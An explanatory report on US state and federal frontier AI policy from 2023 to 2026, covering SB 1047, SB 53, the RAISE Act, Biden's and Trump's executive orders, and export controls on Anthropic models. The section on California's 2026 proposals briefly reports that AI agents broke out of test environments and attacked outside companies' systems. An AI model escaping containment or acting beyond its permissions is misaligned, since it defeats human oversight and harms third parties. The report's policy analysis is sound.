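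Under SB 1047, a developer needed a written safety and security protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before training a model, according to CalMatters, a nonprofit news outlet that tracks California bills. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex.

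The shutdown requirement worried people who work with open-source models, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The final bill applied the requirement only to models that companies directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Companies could not stop employees from telling state officials about a dangerous model, or punish them for doing so. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, operators of large computing clusters would also have to identify customers training advanced models and be able to cut them off, and the state would create a public cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and others who could not afford their own.

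### How the amendments changed it

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions of SB 1047, with some changes tightening the bill and others loosening it. The original bill had a "limited duty exemption", which let developers avoid most of its requirements by certifying that a model had no hazardous capabilities. An Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption and adding outside audits starting in 2028. Legislators later moved that date up to 2026.

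In August the bill became weaker, largely in response to Anthropic. The company had written to legislators in July that it would support the bill if they changed it, and its main complaint was that the state would be prescribing safety methods before anyone knew which ones worked. Legislators accepted many of its suggestions:

- They dropped a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. They kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models, which according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* would have nine members appointed by the governor and the legislature.
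- They limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. A company would pay penalties only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or put the public in imminent danger. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.
- They replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care". The first asks a developer to vouch for an outcome. The second asks it to behave as a careful developer would, which is the usual test in negligence law.
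- They removed the threat of perjury charges for false statements to the state, which opponents had described as jail for programmers.
- They made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a covered model responsible for the result, so that smaller modifications would not turn a start-up into a regulated developer.

The change to "reasonable care" weakened the bill less than it may seem, because California law already holds people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, and the bill still specified what a careful developer had to do. The limit on early penalties mattered more, since a law against catastrophes is most useful before one happens. The attorney general could still have acted on an imminent danger, but only after showing that the danger existed.

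### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, endorsed it. Elon Musk, whose AI company the law would probably have covered, also endorsed it, though he described the decision as a tough call.

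On August 21 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. This was the most favourable position any leading AI lab except Musk's took, though it was not quite an endorsement.

OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same week, fifteen months after Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for regulation. It argued that safety rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. The first argument had some merit, because the bill dealt with weapons and national security. The second was weaker, because a company that moved to Texas would still have to comply if it kept selling to Californians.

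Meta, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the bill. Some prominent AI researchers did too, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. Li argued that developers of open models would hold back for fear of being blamed for what others did with those models.

Opponents also included leading Democrats in Congress. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker from San Francisco, said the bill was well-intentioned but poorly informed. Eight California House Democrats urged Newsom to veto it if it passed. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, had signed the December 2023 letter that criticized the quality of AI safety research. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, much as Raji and Venkatasubramanian had argued about Washington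 the year before. The eight were also defending a local industry, since several represented parts of Silicon Valley or the wider Bay Area.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate gave final approval 30 to 9 the next day. Wiener's office called each vote bipartisan in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

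FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists two Republicans, Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, among the Assembly members who voted yes. At most 46 of the chamber's 62 Democrats can therefore have voted yes, so at least 16 voted no or did not vote.

The Senate vote is harder to call bipartisan. Republicans held nine of the 40 seats, and nine senators voted no, the same number as in a party-line vote. The Senate had passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, so at least eight of the senators who voted no in August had not done so in May, before legislators softened the bill. All four of the bill's listed authors were Democrats.

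The legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate had more than enough votes, but the Assembly was six short of the 54 it needed. No override vote took place.

### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the danger was real and agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also rejected leaving regulation to Washington, writing that a law for California alone might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

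One of Newsom's objections was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, so it could make the public feel safer than it was if smaller, specialized models turned out to be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of using computing power to measure danger, but it supports a broader law. Most companies that wanted a veto complained that the bill covered too much, and a law that met Newsom's objection would have covered the small developers they said they were defending.

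He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system whether or not it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Rules based on use work well for harms such as discrimination, where a hiring tool needs more scrutiny than a spelling checker, but less well for catastrophic misuse. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a homework assistant.

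Newsom's last complaint was that the bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He pointed to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was preparing evidence-based guidance. That was a plausible reason to wait in September 2024, but it became weaker after President Trump took office and changed the institute's name and mission.

CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom but called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected work on new standards the following year. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. One of them, Economic Security California Action, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's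 most promising chance to put guardrails on AI.

### Party and faction

Party affiliation barely predicted where the best-known participants stood on SB 1047. Musk and Andreessen both endorsed Trump in July 2024 but took opposite sides on the bill. Wiener and Pelosi, both San Francisco Democrats, also disagreed on it. People's positions depended more on how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much the rules would cost them or their constituents.

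Party mattered more among state legislators, since few Republicans seem to have voted for the final bill. But Republicans often oppose new requirements for businesses and would probably have been wary of these whoever backed the bill, so their votes do not show that AI safety had become a Democratic position.

The case is weak evidence of how Congress would have behaved. When one party holds three-quarters of the seats, most of the important disagreements on almost any subject happen inside it. Democrats in Sacramento could pass the bill without any Republican votes, so neither party had much reason to turn it into a test of loyalty.

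### Little tech and the investors

The fight over SB 1047 organized one faction more than it divided the parties. Andreessen Horowitz had described the dispute as one between large companies and "little tech", its name for start-ups. In July 2024 its founders, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, published "The Little Tech Agenda", arguing that badly designed regulation protects large companies and crushes new ones.

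The argument was weak when applied directly to SB 1047, because a company that never spent $100 million on training a model, or $10 million on modifying one, had no duties as a developer. The indirect version was stronger, because many start-ups build their products on open models that Meta and others release for free. If Meta could be held responsible for what strangers did with its models, it might stop releasing them, and start-ups would have to buy access from OpenAI or Google. The August amendments reduced this risk but did not remove it, since the original developer still had to take reasonable care against dangerous modifications.

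Opponents also used the argument about effective altruism that had begun in Washington. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which made it easy to present the bill as the movement's project. Critics pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might gain business from mandatory audits. Hendrycks gave up his stake that July. Open Philanthropy's funding does not explain the support of Musk, or of Hinton and Bengio, who had been warning publicly about AI since 2023.

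The investors had seen a state legislature pass binding rules for frontier models in under seven months, and they concluded that they needed to be better organized before the next bill. Horowitz had already said in December 2023 that Andreessen Horowitz would support candidates of either party according to their views on technology. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC with more than $100 million in commitments, which later spent heavily on the midterm elections. Another reason for the launch was the success of a cryptocurrency super PAC in the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz had given that group tens of millions of dollars, and AI investors now had a model to copy.

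### From the expert report to SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In a March 2025 draft, the group called for companies to be more transparent about how they make and run their models, and CalMatters reported that the draft was earning praise. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

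The report was technical and its recommendations were not partisan, but Newsom's office made them part of a dispute with Trump. Congress was considering a budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws, and the office announced the report under the headline *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). In his veto message nine months earlier, when Biden was president, Newsom's only criticism of the federal government was that Congress might fail to act.

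Wiener had introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, in January 2025. In July he rewrote it based on the experts' recommendations. His office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, used their phrase "trust, but verify". The bill now followed advice that Newsom had asked for, which made it awkward for him to object. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

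SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's text requires them to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risks from using their models inside the company. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis. The law also protects whistleblowers and revives CalCompute.

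SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in who decides what is safe enough. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a court could have judged whether the developer had taken reasonable care. SB 53 lets a developer decide how much risk to accept, but the developer breaks the law if it hides that decision or fails to keep to it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill and that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions. One provision lost this way was an earlier draft's requirement for outside audits starting in 2030.

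The concessions weakened SB 53 but reduced opposition to it. Anthropic endorsed the bill outright before the final votes. One Assembly committee approved it 10 to 0, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8. Republicans held ten Senate seats that year, so at least two of them did not vote against it. Still, the Senate margin was not much wider than SB 1047's.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California acted. Its sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, are Democrats. The vote was 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Even if every Democrat voted yes, at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and at least 16 Republicans in the Assembly must have as well. These votes are better evidence of agreement between the parties than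 California's, because the bill was then much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law more closely. The revision removed the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. In both states, a Democratic governor weakened a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed, and in New York many Republicans had voted for the stronger version.

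| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and register with the state |
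| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start date | None | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

In December 2026, SB 53 was in force, and the RAISE Act was law but its duties had not yet begun. New York opened registration for developers on November 10, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later, the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The public will not learn much directly from the incident reports because, as Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes,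 they are exempt from the state's public records law.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It largely copies the other two but adds annual outside audits, a requirement California had dropped. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing (Carson 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. The bill had Democratic sponsors in both chambers, and Edinger (2026), in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, described its support in the legislature as broad. At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law and said many of them were "captive to special interests".

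Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 20% of the country's population and 40% of its AI market. If companies prefer to follow one set of rules everywhere, their laws may be enough to set a national standard for disclosure.

### Who sponsors similar bills

The three enacted laws all come from states where Democrats control the government, but Republicans have also introduced AI safety bills elsewhere. The German Marshall Fund article *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, written after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, counted nine bills with similar requirements that developers be open about safety. Democrats had introduced four, Republicans four, and one had sponsors from both parties. One of the Republican bills, in Utah, would also have required companies to publish child protection plans.

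The count may understate Republican interest. The article names California and New York and then "seven other states", which suggests that the nine bills include the two enacted laws, both introduced by Democrats. If so, Republicans introduced four of the other seven bills and Democrats only two. Either way, Republicans in state legislatures did not treat frontier AI safety as a Democratic issue.

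A single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing one is much harder. By October 2026 only California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This is partly because the White House pressured Republican legislators, most visibly in Utah and Florida. Large Democratic states also have more staff and more AI companies to regulate, so party alone does not explain which states enacted laws. The institute is a conservative think tank, and *Regulating the Frontier* calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

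### California's proposals of 2026

In September 2026 Newsom returned to some of the ideas in SB 1047, which he had vetoed. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies' systems, and several industry leaders had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown. On September 9 Newsom signed two laws on outside auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Nine days later he ordered state agencies to recommend rules on outside evaluations and on a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems in an emergency. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that some of these ideas came from the 2024 bill. That month Hochul said New York could also require a kill switch, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

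The California recommendations, released on November 18, go further than SB 1047. The 2024 bill required companies to be able to shut down their own models. Under the recommendations, the state could order a shutdown when a model posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training as well as after release. Companies would have 48 hours to report most serious incidents, down from 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

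The plan is also meant to make audits more independent. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they would be rehired. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would license auditors and might assign them to companies instead of letting labs choose their own. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation.

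Newsom's change of position has at least two explanations. One is new evidence. In 2024 he had asked for an empirical basis, and by 2026 AI agents had attacked real companies. Another is his political situation. By then a Republican was president, and Newsom was widely expected to run for the office in 2028. He released the plan in Washington and accused Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", although he also invited Trump and Congress to adopt the plan. Three of the four experts who advised on it had worked for Democratic administrations. This gives Republicans a reason they did not have with SB 1047 to see the proposals as part of a Democratic campaign, although it does not make the proposals less sound.

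Newsom wanted the legislature to act on AI safety within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, also a Democrat, promised quick action in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). On December 7, legislators introduced a package of bills that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

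Two of that day's bills show how far the debate had moved since 2024. AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, builds on SB 53. SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would limit the share of computing power that companies may devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. It could also cap how fast AI capabilities advance, with the government adjusting the limits over time. Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed both bills in the commentary *RTFB* and said that a year earlier SB 27 would have been far outside what politicians were willing to discuss.

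## Biden's executive order, its revocation and what replaced it

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which gave companies that build frontier models their first binding duties under federal policy. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office. In June 2026, Trump signed his own order on reviewing powerful models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already in use.

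### What the order required

Biden's order directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 specific actions in eight policy areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024). Catastrophic risk was only one of its many concerns, which also included privacy, labor unions, competition, consumer protection and the government's own use of AI.

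The safety rules applied to what the order called "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, defines these as large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such a threat: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

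A company that was developing such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response

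Until the Commerce Department set a technical definition, these duties covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. But companies did not have to pass any test, fix problems found in testing or wait for permission to release a model.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law best known for letting presidents direct industry toward defense needs. In a separate section, he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He used emergency economic powers for that section, as he told Congress in a notice printed as *House Document 118-75*. The underlying national emergency, over malicious cyber activity, dated from 2015. Trump had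 extended it to cloud services on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office.

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute after the order. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, says the institute was meant to ensure that leading models did not pose excessive risks. It could not compel cooperation, so it tested models under voluntary agreements with companies, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

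Another of the order's eight principles was "advancing equity and civil rights". Biden wrote that irresponsible AI had deepened existing inequities, and cited his earlier order on racial equity as something to build on. Defense One (2024) reported that by July 2024 this principle had helped produce guidance on government use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to AI in health programs.

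Race had already divided state legislators on AI. Biden's order covered both racial equity and biological weapons, so anyone who disliked the racial equity provisions had a reason to campaign against the entire order.

### How Republican opposition formed

At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it on his first day and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). The pledge entered the Republican platform in July 2024 (Fortune, 2024). The platform called the order "dangerous" and said it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In its place, Republicans promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

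The complaint about censorship drew on a wider suspicion of "woke AI", the idea that companies were building liberal opinions into chatbots. That suspicion had grown in February 2024, when Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of Nazi soldiers. Biden's order did not cause those images, and an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), pointed out that the order did not restrict speech. The complaint had some basis in the order's equity provisions, but none in its reporting rules for frontier models.

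Conservatives also objected that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act abused a law meant for national defense. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued more broadly in *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree". This objection concerns how Biden acted, so a person could hold it and still want Congress to pass the same reporting duty. It would also apply to much of what Trump did in 2026.

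Another objection was the burden on start-ups. J.D. Vance, soon to be Trump's vice president, argued that AI rules would "make it actually harder for new entrants" to innovate, according to a quotation collected by Improve the News. As with SB 1047, few if any start-ups could afford to train a model large enough for the rules to cover. The argument was more reasonable as a worry about the future, because the order let the Commerce Department redefine the threshold whenever it saw fit, and a start-up planning several years ahead could not know what the threshold would be.

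Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalists who had fought SB 1047, explained their support for Trump on their podcast that July. They objected to Biden's treatment of cryptocurrency, his AI order and the proposed billionaire tax. Andreessen called the tax the final straw, so AI safety policy was perhaps not the decisive grievance. He also said that summer that he feared the country would "deliberately hamstring" itself on AI while China moved ahead.

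In December 2024 Andreessen gave the journalist Bari Weiss another reason. He said Biden officials had told him that spring not to bother funding AI start-ups, because the government would work with only a few large companies. The executive order contains no such plan and commits the government to a market in which "small developers and entrepreneurs" can compete. Its text does not show what officials said in private. The investors were reacting partly to what they thought the administration would do next.

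Some of the opposition to the order was vague. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the AI company Scale and one of the technology leaders who had embraced Trump, told the Associated Press after the revocation that the order was too long. He declined to name anything harmful in it and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with". Someone judging a policy by who signed it would probably answer this way, but a businessman might also have wanted to avoid a dispute over details that week.

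### The revocation

Trump kept his promise in an order called "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which revoked a long list of Biden's orders. Section 2(ggg) revoked the AI order, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* on the legal reference site Counsel Stack.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he set a policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and said AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

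The new order mentions safety only when it cites the title of Biden's order. It does not keep the reporting duty or explain why the government no longer needs it. Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science office and helped design his approach to AI, called this a "politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement". She had an interest in defending the policy, but she was right that there was no replacement at the time.

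### What ended and what survived

Much of Biden's order consisted of one-time tasks, most of which were finished by the time Trump revoked it. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, says that the Biden administration had reported meeting nearly every deadline by the end of 2024. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, said the reports were written and anyone could build on them. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that finished work would probably stay in place unless agencies replaced it.

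| Part of the 2023 policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Duty to report frontier models, test results and large computing clusters | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Equity and civil rights principles | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| Agency reports and studies | Mostly finished in 2024, and still available |
| Nondiscrimination rule for AI in health programs | Already a regulation, so revoking the order did not cancel it |
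| Guidance on how agencies use and buy AI | Replaced in April 2025 by new guidance that kept safeguards for "high-impact" uses |
| AI Safety Institute | Renamed in June 2025 |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Taken up again in the July 2025 AI Action Plan |

The first row matters most for AI safety. Companies could still share test results voluntarily, but the government could no longer require them to. It is unclear how much the government lost, because the exchanges were confidential and the public knows little about how they worked.

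Trump also left two of Biden's last orders in force for a while. One was meant to speed up the building of data centers, partly by leasing federal land. When a reporter asked about it, Trump did not seem familiar with it but said, "That sounds to me like it's something that I would like". In July 2025 he replaced it with his own order on data centers, which also offered federal land. The two presidents' policies overlapped more than their speeches did, since much of the standard-setting in Biden's 2023 order had also followed orders from Trump's first term.

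### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal* describes a shift in the center's mission toward standards, national security and competitiveness.

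The institute's main activity continued. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, reported in May 2026 that CAISI was testing models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part since 2024, and other labs had recently joined. The center was still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and still tested for abilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It had dropped the word "safety" from its name, which may have helped protect the work because Republicans no longer had a Biden institute to abolish.

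### Vance in Paris and the AI Action Plan

Between the revocation and the renaming, Vance gave Republicans their clearest cue yet. On February 11, 2025, he told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also urged governments to be suspicious when large companies ask for safety rules, since those rules may protect the companies from competitors. Raji had made nearly the same argument about large companies from the left in 2023.

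Vance did add that not all safety concerns should be abandoned. But few people repeated that part, and after the speech any Republican who campaigned on AI safety would have appeared to contradict the vice president.

The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, was friendlier to the subject than the speech. The law firm Paul Hastings counted more than 90 federal policy actions in it, under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Most were about building faster. A smaller group dealt with catastrophic risk:

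- CAISI was to test frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, including risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
- Agencies were to fund research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and on ways to control them.
- Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. Biden's order had started a similar policy that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves, whereas the plan called for enforcement.

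The plan also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. The administration cut the language about social harms but kept the biosecurity measures and made one of them stricter, which shows fairly precisely what it considered partisan.

The legal and policy journal Just Security noted with some surprise that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations. Their caution was sensible, since a recommendation to test models doesn't require any company to do so. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three orders to carry out parts of it. One barred federal agencies from buying "woke AI", which restricted what government contractors' models could output even though the administration opposed regulating AI.

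### The return of review in June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with a breakthrough ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. This gave the White House a reason to examine models before others could use them. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in late May the White House invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order, then abruptly called off the signing. Trump apparently thought the draft regulated too much. On June 2 he signed a nearly identical version without a public ceremony.

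The main change was to the maximum time the government could spend reviewing a model, which fell from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final order, according to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Some in the industry had asked for 14 days. The signed version also added the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, to the officials the lead agencies had to consult.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a two-step review. Agencies first develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of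 critical infrastructure.

The public gets access to a model after the trusted partners do, and the order does not limit how long those partners may have exclusive access. Several summaries therefore understate the possible delay by placing the 30 days before public release.

Under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House went further in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. It denied conducting any oversight of AI models, saying "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. Although the order rebuilds a form of federal review, it opens by praising Trump for removing the constraints that "the prior administration" had placed on developers.

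The marketing news site PPC Land described the order as closely mirroring the requirement Trump had revoked. The two were similar, but Biden had required companies to hand over the results of their own tests, while Trump invited them to hand over the model itself, which reveals much more. The 2026 version was therefore more intrusive for companies that took part, though none were legally required to.

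### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

The voluntary approach lasted ten days. On June 12 Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before exporting or transferring Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its foreign employees. The letter extended controls designed for goods and technical data to AI models and access to them, a step that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Although the restriction covered only foreigners, Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

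The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic said the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

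Next, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a wider release on July 8.

Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and Fable was back online the next day. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick said the two weeks of work ensured that Fable had "alignment" with U.S. interests. Safety researchers use the same word for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend.

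The administration's motives are disputed. Mythos had worrying abilities, and any government might have wanted time to examine it. But the Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were punishing a company they disliked and called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". Two weeks later the administration also approached OpenAI, which was on good terms with the White House. This suggests that the feud was not the whole explanation, but it may still have played a part, since the administration gave Anthropic an order and only made a request to OpenAI.

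### A license in all but name

Critics on the right and the left concluded that the government was now licensing models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Two months later, the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argued that Biden's rules for AI and cloud companies had been small by comparison.

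The Center for American Progress is close to the Democratic Party, but its criticism is more specific than a simple switch of party positions. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant that power, along with disclosure, judicial review and other limits. Its main fear is that an administration could show favouritism, for example by naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee.

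PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) described companies that had bet on Trump's hands-off approach and now yearned for "Biden-style regulation". Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, blamed the confusion on the administration's earlier dismissal of the risks. He told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS repeated, that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", and he called what followed "almost vibes-based". Khan was defending his own side's record, and he overlooked CAISI, which had kept testing models throughout. But the June order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, so the government was not making full use of the experts it had.

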